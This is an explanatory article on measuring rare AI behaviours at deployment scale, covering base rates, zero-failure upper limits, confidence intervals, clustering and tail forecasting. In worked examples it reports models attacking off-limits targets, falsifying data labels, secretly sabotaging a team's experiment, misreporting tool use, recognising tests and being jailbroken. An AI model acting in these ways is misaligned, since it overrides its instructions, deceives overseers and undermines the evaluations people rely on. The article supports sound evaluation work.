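# Measuring Rare AI Behaviors at Deployment Scale: Base Rates and Statistical Power

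## How a one-in-a-million behavior becomes a daily event

A large language model writes a reply by choosing each next fragment of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can produce different replies. Almost all of them may be harmless, but occasionally the model does something harmful, such as reporting a software test that it never ran or, when working as an agent with access to a computer, deleting files that its user wanted to keep. Developers look for such behaviors before release by running the model on sets of test prompts, called evaluations. After release, the model answers real requests from people and other software, called production traffic, which far outnumber the cases in any evaluation.

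Measuring rare behaviors at deployment scale means estimating how often a released model does something its developer never wants it to do, when the behavior is so uncommon that an ordinary evaluation will probably miss it. Much of the difficulty arises because evaluations are far smaller than deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

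### Expected counts and the chance of at least one

Let p be the base rate, or prevalence, of a behavior, which is the share of interactions in which it truly occurs. If the model reports a test it never ran in 3 of every million replies, the base rate is 3 in a million. Let N be the exposure, the number of interactions in which the behavior could have occurred. Exposure is often smaller than total traffic. For example, a model can misreport a software test only in conversations that involve code. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and 10 million involve code, the exposure for this behavior is 10 million a day, and p must be a share of those 10 million.

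Each interaction adds p to the expected number of events, so the expected number over N interactions is Np, even if the events are not independent.

The chance of at least one event takes another step. A single interaction passes without the behavior with probability 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, all N of them pass without it with probability (1 − p)^N. Whatever probability remains belongs to the outcomes with one event or more:

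P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so only the product Np matters. A one-in-a-thousand behavior in a thousand trials has the same 63% chance of turning up as a one-in-a-million behavior in a million trials. For p = one in a million:

| Interactions (N) | Expected events (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
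| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

In the row for a million trials, a test would contain one event on average, but the count would vary. About 37% of such tests would contain no event, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more.

If a behavior occurs on average once in a million interactions, a team that tests 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of never seeing it. At 100 million interactions a day, the same model would produce it about 100 times daily, with a standard deviation of about 10 (roughly the square root of the count). The largest services handle far more interactions than this. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. With one reply per message, a one-in-a-million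 fault would occur about 2,500 times a day.

The weak assumption here is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that they arrive in bursts, because people share a prompt that triggers one and 20 people try it. The expected count in a million interactions is still one failure, but this is only one-twentieth of a burst, so the chance of seeing any failure drops from 63% to about 5%. A test that finds no failures is therefore even less reassuring than the table suggests.

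Prompts also differ in how likely they are to trigger a behavior. Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own "elicitation probability". To calculate the chance that the behavior never occurs, they replace (1 − p)^N with the product of the prompts' individual chances of not triggering it. If the prompts are independent random draws from the same traffic, (1 − p)^N still works, with p as the average elicitation probability.

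### What counts as one opportunity

The rate of a behavior can change by a factor of hundreds depending on what counts as an "interaction." The unit of analysis, which is what the analyst counts as one opportunity for the behavior, can be a single reply, a whole conversation, a whole agent task, or sometimes one user over one week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in any one week. These figures describe what users write rather than what the model does, but the arithmetic is the same. Both figures are equally correct. The per-user figure is higher because a person who sends dozens of messages in a week is counted even if only one of them shows these signs.

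The same page gives figures of 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages for suicidal thoughts and plans. The per-user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the per-message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The threefold gap therefore reflects differences in both unit and definition, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

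The gap gets much wider with agents, which work by issuing tool calls, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, and using each result to continue. The full record of one task, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agentic trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a task takes 300 calls, and each carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a destructive action, the chance of at least one destructive action during the task is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300, or about 0.03%, which is about one task in 3,300.

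For a chatbot, the rate increases less. If a conversation has ten replies, a behavior that appears in one in a million replies will appear in roughly one in 100,000 conversations.

These conversions also assume that actions are independent, and agents can violate that assumption. An agent that has started down a bad path may well take ten destructive actions in a row. If bad actions always came in runs of ten, 300 actions per task at one in a million each would put the behavior in about one task in 33,000, because the same number of bad actions would be spread over a tenth as many tasks. In general, with k actions per task and a rate of q per action, the share of affected tasks is between q (when a bad task is bad in every action) and kq (when no task contains more than one bad action). An analyst who knows only the rate per action can't tell where in that range the share falls, and has to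 count the affected tasks in the trajectories.

If a task takes about 300 actions, two developers could publish rates of "one in a million" and "one in 3,300" for models that behave identically, because one counts per action and the other per task. Mixing the two units also causes errors within a single calculation. Multiplying a rate of one per million actions by a million tasks gives one expected event, when the correct figure is about 300.

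### Errors in labeling, and the power of a study

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so software does the counting. Sometimes the software is a classifier trained for the purpose. Often it is a grader, a language model instructed to decide whether a reply or a trajectory shows the behavior. Williams and colleagues used such graders to label the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehavior.

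A grader can miss a false report or flag an honest one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies falsely claim that the model ran a test. The grader flags 8 of those 10, along with 20 of the 990 honest replies.

- Recall is the share of true cases that the grader flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 20 out of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true ones: 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

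People often confuse the last two. The grader here wrongly flags only 2% of honest replies, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong because honest replies are so much more common. The share of wrong flags rises as the behavior gets rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

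Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. If detection means finding at least one case and the grader is perfect, the at-least-one formula gives a power of 1% for a 10,000-case test of a one-in-a-million behavior. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which here would take about 1.6 million cases. A grader with 80% recall raises the requirement to 2 million because it misses a fifth of the events.

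### Why a test can come out clean when deployment does not

Suppose a behavior occurs at a rate p_test across m evaluation cases and at a rate p_use across N deployment cases. We should expect about m × p_test events in the evaluation and about N × p_use in deployment. An evaluation can miss a behavior that later appears in deployment because m is too small or because p_test is lower than p_use, and these two problems need very different remedies.

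Too few samples is the case where the two rates are equal and m is just too small. Jones and colleagues isolate it by assuming that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and failures still slip past. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a paper from 2026 on *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026)

(That last sentence came out garbled. The paragraph below replaces the one it belongs to.)

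Even when the two rates are equal, an evaluation can miss rare failures because m, the number of samples, is too small. Jones and colleagues isolate this problem by assuming that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and evaluations still miss failures under that assumption. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) formally describes the same situation as one where the expected number of rare failures is far below one in the evaluation but about one or more in deployment. A forecast fitted to such an evaluation uses only ordinary cases, so it is too low whenever the rare failure is worse than the worst ordinary one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a run of 1 million is unlikely to contain. The formula gives a 9.5% chance that it would.

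Even very large tests can fail to measure behaviors that would occur many times a day in deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzes about 1.3 million past conversations and says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior slightly rarer than that could occur about 12,000 times a day.

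Unrepresentative prompts are a different problem, and running more of them does not fix it. Williams and colleagues mention that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behavior in agents. If every tool in a test environment works, p_test for that behavior may be close to zero, and ten million runs would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. Tests can also overestimate the rate. Developers often choose test prompts because earlier models failed on them, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult mental-health evaluations do not represent average production traffic. An earlier GPT-5 model complied with the desired behavior in only 27% of one such set, but that figure is a poor guide to how it handled ordinary messages.

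A model may also recognize the test and act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all internally distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. This distinction need not change behavior, but where it does, a larger test improves the estimate of how the model behaves under test without improving the estimate of p_use.

Sample size is the easiest of these problems to address, because we can calculate its effect from m, N and p alone. The other two require evidence about what the prompts contain and how the model responds to them.

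### Rate is not risk

How often a behavior occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. Expected harm is the number of events times the average harm of each, or N × p × s, where s is severity. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a formatting error that costs its reader ten cents' worth of time, and one in 10 million leads an agent to destroy a database worth $1 million. Over 100 million interactions, the formatting error occurs 100,000 times and costs $10,000, while agents destroy 10 databases worth $10 million in total. The rarer behavior does a thousand times the damage, but a 10,000-case test would almost certainly contain only the formatting error.

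Severity is usually harder to estimate than frequency, and an average may not mean much for the worst outcomes. Jones and colleagues point out that for high-stakes risks a single failure can be catastrophic. The chance of at least one failure over the whole life of the deployment then matters more than the expected number per day. OpenAI, which also tests on large samples of ordinary traffic, still recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

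Hostile users also complicate the calculation because they do not sample at random. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, that fails in thousands of evaluation attempts but works after a million in deployment. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who scripts 20,000 attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from near misses and reword their prompts, which raises their chance of success per attempt. The paper's misuse experiments cover only attackers who do not adapt in this way. A base rate for misuse reflects the attackers who were active when it was measured, and it can become useless within a month if a single working prompt becomes public.

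## What a test with no observed failures can rule out

Suppose a team runs 10,000 test cases, checks every one and never sees the behavior it was looking for. This result puts an upper limit on the behavior's rate, because a common enough behavior would almost certainly have appeared at least once. The estimated rate is zero divided by 10,000, or zero, but that doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

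### The rule of three

A test of n independent cases comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes, so we can ask how large p could be before a clean result would be too much of a coincidence. The usual cutoff is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or in round numbers

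upper 95% confidence limit ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand cases with no failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, where n is the number of cases.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, after a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. Depending on the series, the absence of injuries was compatible with a true rate of 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is also close in small samples. For 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%.

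The limit of 3/n means that if the true rate were 3/n, a clean test would happen one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n, because the derivation does not assign a probability to the rate. A high limit also does not mean that a model is dangerous. As Eypasch points out, a small series has a higher limit than a large one simply because it is small.

The rule can also help plan the size of a test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from a public collection. They note that a behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes 3 million cases with no failures.

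Public AI safety tests are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight of them. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best support an upper limit of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. The largest of the eight, with 2,100 items, can at best support a limit of 1 in 701. A model that answered 1 in 1,000 such requests harmfully would still have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time.

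All these limits apply only to requests like those in the test. As Kaur points out, a test with no observed failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment without a separate argument that deployment requests are like the test requests.

### Intervals when a few events turn up

With one or more events, an analyst needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the reasoning above. After k events in n cases, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

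lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

With no events in n trials, the two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives 3/n because it puts the whole 5% on one side. Published limits may follow either convention, so it helps to check which one each uses before comparing them.

The calculation is simpler for rare behaviors. When p is small, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number λ = np. The lower limit on λ is half of a chi-square percentile with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half of one with 2k + 2. These limits don't depend on n, so one short table works for tests of any size, and dividing its entries by n gives the limits on the rate.

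The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It updates a weak prior for the rate, Beta(½, ½), to Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) and cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. Williams and colleagues use the mean of the updated distribution, (k + ½)/(n + 1), as their estimate whenever they need the ratio of two rates, because a zero count would otherwise make the ratio zero or infinite.

The table gives 95% limits on the expected number of events. The last column uses the normal approximation common in opinion polls (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors).

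| Events seen (k) | Exact (Poisson) | Jeffreys | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 4.7 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 82 to 121 | 80 to 120 |

A published count shows how much the choice of interval matters. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports giving Astra simulated hacking challenges whose instructions put the internet off limits. The model attacked outside targets anyway in 2 of 500 samples, or 0.4%. The exact interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4% and the Jeffreys interval from 0.08% to 1.3%. The normal approximation runs from −0.15% to 0.95%, so it includes impossible negative rates and excludes plausible rates above 0.95%.

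The normal approximation does even worse when a test records no events, because its interval then has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give this as one reason to avoid the method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. For rare behaviors, a few hundred items is too low a threshold, because the approximation's reliability depends on the number of events rather than the number of items, and it is still unreliable for a test of a million cases that contains only two events.

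Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that when the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% normal interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because the extra case moves the upper end of the interval for a count of one from just above 0.5% to just below it, and a count of one is common at that sample size. Textbooks often allow the normal approximation once the expected count reaches 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% at 5 and 92.6% at 10, however large the sample.

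They also call the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully conservative and recommend the Jeffreys interval, among others, for general use. For a safety claim, the extra width seems worth accepting, especially after a test with no observed failures, when the Jeffreys upper limit is too low. Their modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit in that case.

### How many events a useful estimate needs

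A Poisson count of k has a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative standard error is about √k/k, or 1/√k. An estimate within 20% either way at 95% confidence requires 1.96/√k = 0.2, which gives k ≈ 96, or roughly 100 events.

At a base rate of one in a million, observing 100 events takes about 100 million cases, and a person or program has to label each one. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 800 working years. Software is faster, but its labeling errors would affect the count. Halving the margin of error to 10% would take four times as many cases.

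Many decisions need much less. Ten events are enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two, which can distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-10,000 problem. Sheahan and Carroll describe their 100,000 samples as reaching rates as low as 0.001%, which is one event. The exact interval around one event is much wider, spanning a factor of 220, so at that level they know the behavior exists but not much about how common it is.

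### Apollo Research's 20,000 clean runs

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, or 0.17% (exact interval 0.10% to 0.27%). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. Even with so few runs, Sol's interval of 27% to 46% is far above Astra's.

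Apollo also ran a control version whose prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. The explanation clearly had an effect, because at the baseline rate we would expect 34 false labels in 20,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a hundred trillion. But the test can't rule out a rate just under 1 in 6,700, which would mean nearly 15,000 false labels in 100 million such tasks.

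Apollo has reasons for caution about these figures beyond statistical uncertainty. The testing period was short, at three days. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reported reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. For these reasons, Apollo believes that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

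If 41% of the control runs had been aware of the test and behaved well for that reason alone, about 11,800 informative runs would remain, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 3,900. The effect could be larger, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. If it recognized the test in every run, the 20,000 clean results would put no limit on its behavior elsewhere.

### Searching for behaviors nobody has named

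Apollo knew what it was looking for. A developer also wants to know whether a new model does something bad that nobody has thought to look for, and a search that finds no failures rules out less in that case.

Williams and colleagues calculated what their audit could rule out in the OpenAI study that forecasts a model's behavior by replaying past conversations. Before looking at their sample of GPT-5.4's real traffic, they registered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behavior occurred at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". They assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new types to find. They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold.

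The last two numbers combine simply. The chance that at least one of ten things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each type has at most a 0.5% chance of escaping, the total is at most 5%. The threshold θ is then the rate at which a behavior would occur 9 times or fewer with probability 0.5%:

P(Binomial(N, θ) ≤ 9) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

Under the Poisson distribution, the expected count, Nθ, is 20. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so θ = 20/700,000 = 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000.

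The audit needs ten occurrences to recognize a new behavior, but the expected count has to be 20, because a behavior that occurs 10 times on average will occur fewer than 10 times in nearly half of samples. The ordinary rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 233,000 for 700,000 clean conversations, assuming one behavior that the audit would recognize from a single occurrence. Dividing the 5% among ten types raises the limit to 1 in 132,000, and also requiring ten occurrences raises it to 1 in 35,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a new behavior just under that last limit could occur almost 2,900 times daily.

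The audit found no new type of behavior, as the hypothesis predicted. How much this rules out depends almost entirely on the assumption that the audit catches anything that occurs ten times. Assuming 100 possible types instead of 10 would only move the threshold to about 1 in 29,500. But if the audit recognized just one occurrence in five and still needed ten recognized cases, the expected count would have to be 100, and the threshold would be 1 in 7,000. The audit cannot rule out a deception that leaves no visible trace in the reply or the reasoning, however often it occurs.

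There is little direct evidence on this point. In a retrospective check, the audit did detect "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one relatively common behavior. At the rate they later measured in GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 250 examples, and a pattern with 250 examples is much easier to find than one with ten.

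### When cases are not independent

Every limit so far counts n independent cases. Real tests often run the same prompt many times, or take thousands of tasks from one customer, and such cases tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed whole households or villages, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the intraclass correlation ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the cases in a cluster can be treated as independent, and if ρ is 1, each cluster provides only as much information as a single case. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

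Suppose a test runs each of 1,000 prompts 10 times, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,800 independent cases. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 3,300 if all the runs were independent.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is only a first approximation, but we can check it here. Suppose that a few prompts trigger the behavior half the time and the rest never do, which makes ρ almost exactly 0.5. Running each prompt ten times will expose nearly every susceptible one. If we see no failures on 1,000 prompts, then at most about 3 in 1,000 are susceptible. Since those prompts trigger the behavior half the time, the limit on the rate is 1.5 in 1,000, or 1 in 667, which is close to the limit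 we got from the effective sample size.

In the same example, running each prompt 100 times instead of 10 would raise the effective sample size only from about 1,800 to 1,980. More runs can never raise it above 2,000, which is the number of prompts divided by ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this limit in a related setting, where language models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

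Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is slight. If 100,000 agent tasks come from 50 customers with 2,000 tasks each, a ρ of just 0.01 gives a design effect of 21, which leaves fewer than 4,800 effective cases. Apollo's control runs are a more extreme example because they all use one simulated task. They provide 20,000 draws for estimating how Astra behaves in that task, but only a single cluster for estimating how it behaves in research tasks in general.

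Clustering also makes published counts hard to interpret. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

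*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for ordinary scores, which estimate the correlation from the data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that these errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that some benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. In a test with no observed failures, every result is the same, so the clustered standard error is zero and the data contain no information about ρ. An analyst then has to take ρ from earlier tests in which the behavior did occur, or assume a pessimistic value.

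### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers who build flight-control software faced this problem long before language models. Their targets are often about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

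Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that such reliability therefore cannot be measured statistically. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. Developers of language models face the same temptation to multiply rates. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one case in 1,000, the rate of undetected misbehavior is one in a million only if the monitor's miss rate is no higher on the cases in which the model actually misbehaves.

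Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by calculating how likely a clean record is to continue. If every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, then after n clean cases the chance that the next N are also clean is about n/(n + N). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing thus has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. A model with a million clean test cases would have about a 1% chance of getting through 100 million interactions without a failure.

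Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that each trial is short and cheap. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled three billion messages in little more than a day. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum for an evaluation, but OpenAI has already sampled 700,000 conversations. However, a model gets traffic on this scale only after release, when failures affect real users. By the time a developer has labeled enough of that traffic, a new model may have replaced the one that produced it.

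The main reply to the 1993 argument is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including real prior knowledge in the calculation and warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. For example, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior changes the 1% above to 10% with the same data. The paper adds that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions when people use them later. For instance, a developer that ranked problems by their upper limits would put the least-tested behavior first, even if it had excellent reasons to think that behavior was rare.

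After a test with no failures, confidence that a behavior is gone can come largely from prior knowledge rather than from the test. Suppose engineers remove the training data that caused a behavior. Before testing, they think there is a 90% chance that the behavior is gone and a 10% chance that it persists at its old rate of 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 cases without a failure, the chance that it persists falls to 0.55%. If the old rate was one in a million, the same test only lowers that chance from 10% to 9.7%, so their confidence rests almost entirely on their understanding of the fix. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such background evidence could ever be strong enough to support the most extreme claims.

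A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can also substitute for a larger test. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, a sustained attempt to provoke the behavior, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign failed, that would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without the behavior in a test meant to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The 90% figure has to come from running the campaign on a model known to have the problem, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a figure. The figure would also be too high for a model that recognizes the campaign as a test and behaves well until it ends.

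## Forecasting the worst cases from a smaller test

Two models that each misbehave once in a million replies can differ in how their failures are spread across prompts. One might have the same one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving on every prompt, while another might always misbehave on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A test that samples one reply per prompt cannot distinguish them, however large it is, because a randomly drawn prompt has the same chance of producing a failure from either model.

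Anyone who finds the second model's trigger can produce the behavior at will, but a developer who finds it can block it. The first model has no trigger, and someone who sent it the same prompt 1,000 times would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing the behavior even once.

### Rerunning a flagged case

To find out which kind of model it has, a developer can rerun a prompt that produced the behavior, say 20 times. The second model would fail every time, while the first would almost certainly pass every time, since its chance of failing even once in the 20 reruns is 0.002%. The developer has to leave the original failure out of the count, because that failure was the reason for choosing the prompt.

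A model can also have both kinds of risk, and rerunning a random sample of flagged cases shows the proportion of each. If half of a model's failures come from a few prompts that always trigger them and half are spread thinly over all prompts, about half of the flagged cases will fail on every rerun and the rest will rarely fail again. For prompts between these extremes, 20 reruns give only a rough estimate of the failure probability. Even if none fails, the probability could be as high as 14%.

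Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used this kind of repetition on simulated agent tasks that they had found by searching for failures. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (exact interval 32% to 77%), Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, and ten other models in none of their 200 runs combined. Gemini's sabotage was therefore repeatable, but 20 runs are too few to distinguish Kimi's rate from those of the other ten, and Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models this way. They had also refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might have sabotaged the experiment in a different version. These rates don't measure how often real agents end up in such a situation.

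Real models seem to have a lot of risk spread thinly across many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Grading errors could explain some of that increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests that got only harmless replies.

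Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A developer who reruns only the exact wording of a flagged prompt could badly misjudge the risk from similar prompts.

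### Three measures of risk

Each prompt has its own chance p of triggering the behavior, called its elicitation probability. The base rate is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts, so it doesn't show the difference between the two models. Jones and colleagues instead forecast three quantities from the highest elicitation probabilities.

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
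- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For the two models above and a million prompts, only the last measure comes out the same:

| | Equal risk on every prompt | All risk on one prompt in a million |
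|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 100% if a trigger turns up (63% chance), otherwise 0 |
| Behavior frequency, τ = 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63%, averaged over possible sets of prompts |

### The Gumbel-tail method

If a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, every result is the same, but each prompt's probability of eliciting a failure may be anywhere from one in a trillion to one in ten. If the highest of these probabilities follow a pattern, we can extend that pattern to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

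Probabilities are awkward to extend directly because they span many orders of magnitude and cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A p of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of −2.2, 1 in 1,000 gives −1.9, 50% gives 0.4 and 99% gives 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line fitted to the scores never predicts an impossible probability.

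Next, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest of many independent draws tends toward one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Elicitation scores need not follow the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation increases. They suggest that drawing more prompts is like searching harder for a bad one. This analogy makes the line plausible, but the main evidence for it has to come from experiments.

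To fit a and b, they take the ten highest scores in the test and run an ordinary least-squares regression of log S on ψ. The i-th highest of m scores has an estimated S of i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000. (Jones and colleagues do not state this formula, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* found that it matches their plotted points.)

The last step is to find the score Q(n) that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

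−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this result as −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign on b and does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* has the correct sign. The difference is large enough that anyone who codes the printed formula should notice it.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has p = 10⁻⁴ and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has p = 10⁻³. The line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. Because ψ rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in n, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time. Here the exponent falls from 4 to 3, so it keeps shrinking by a quarter:

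| Rarity of the prompt | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
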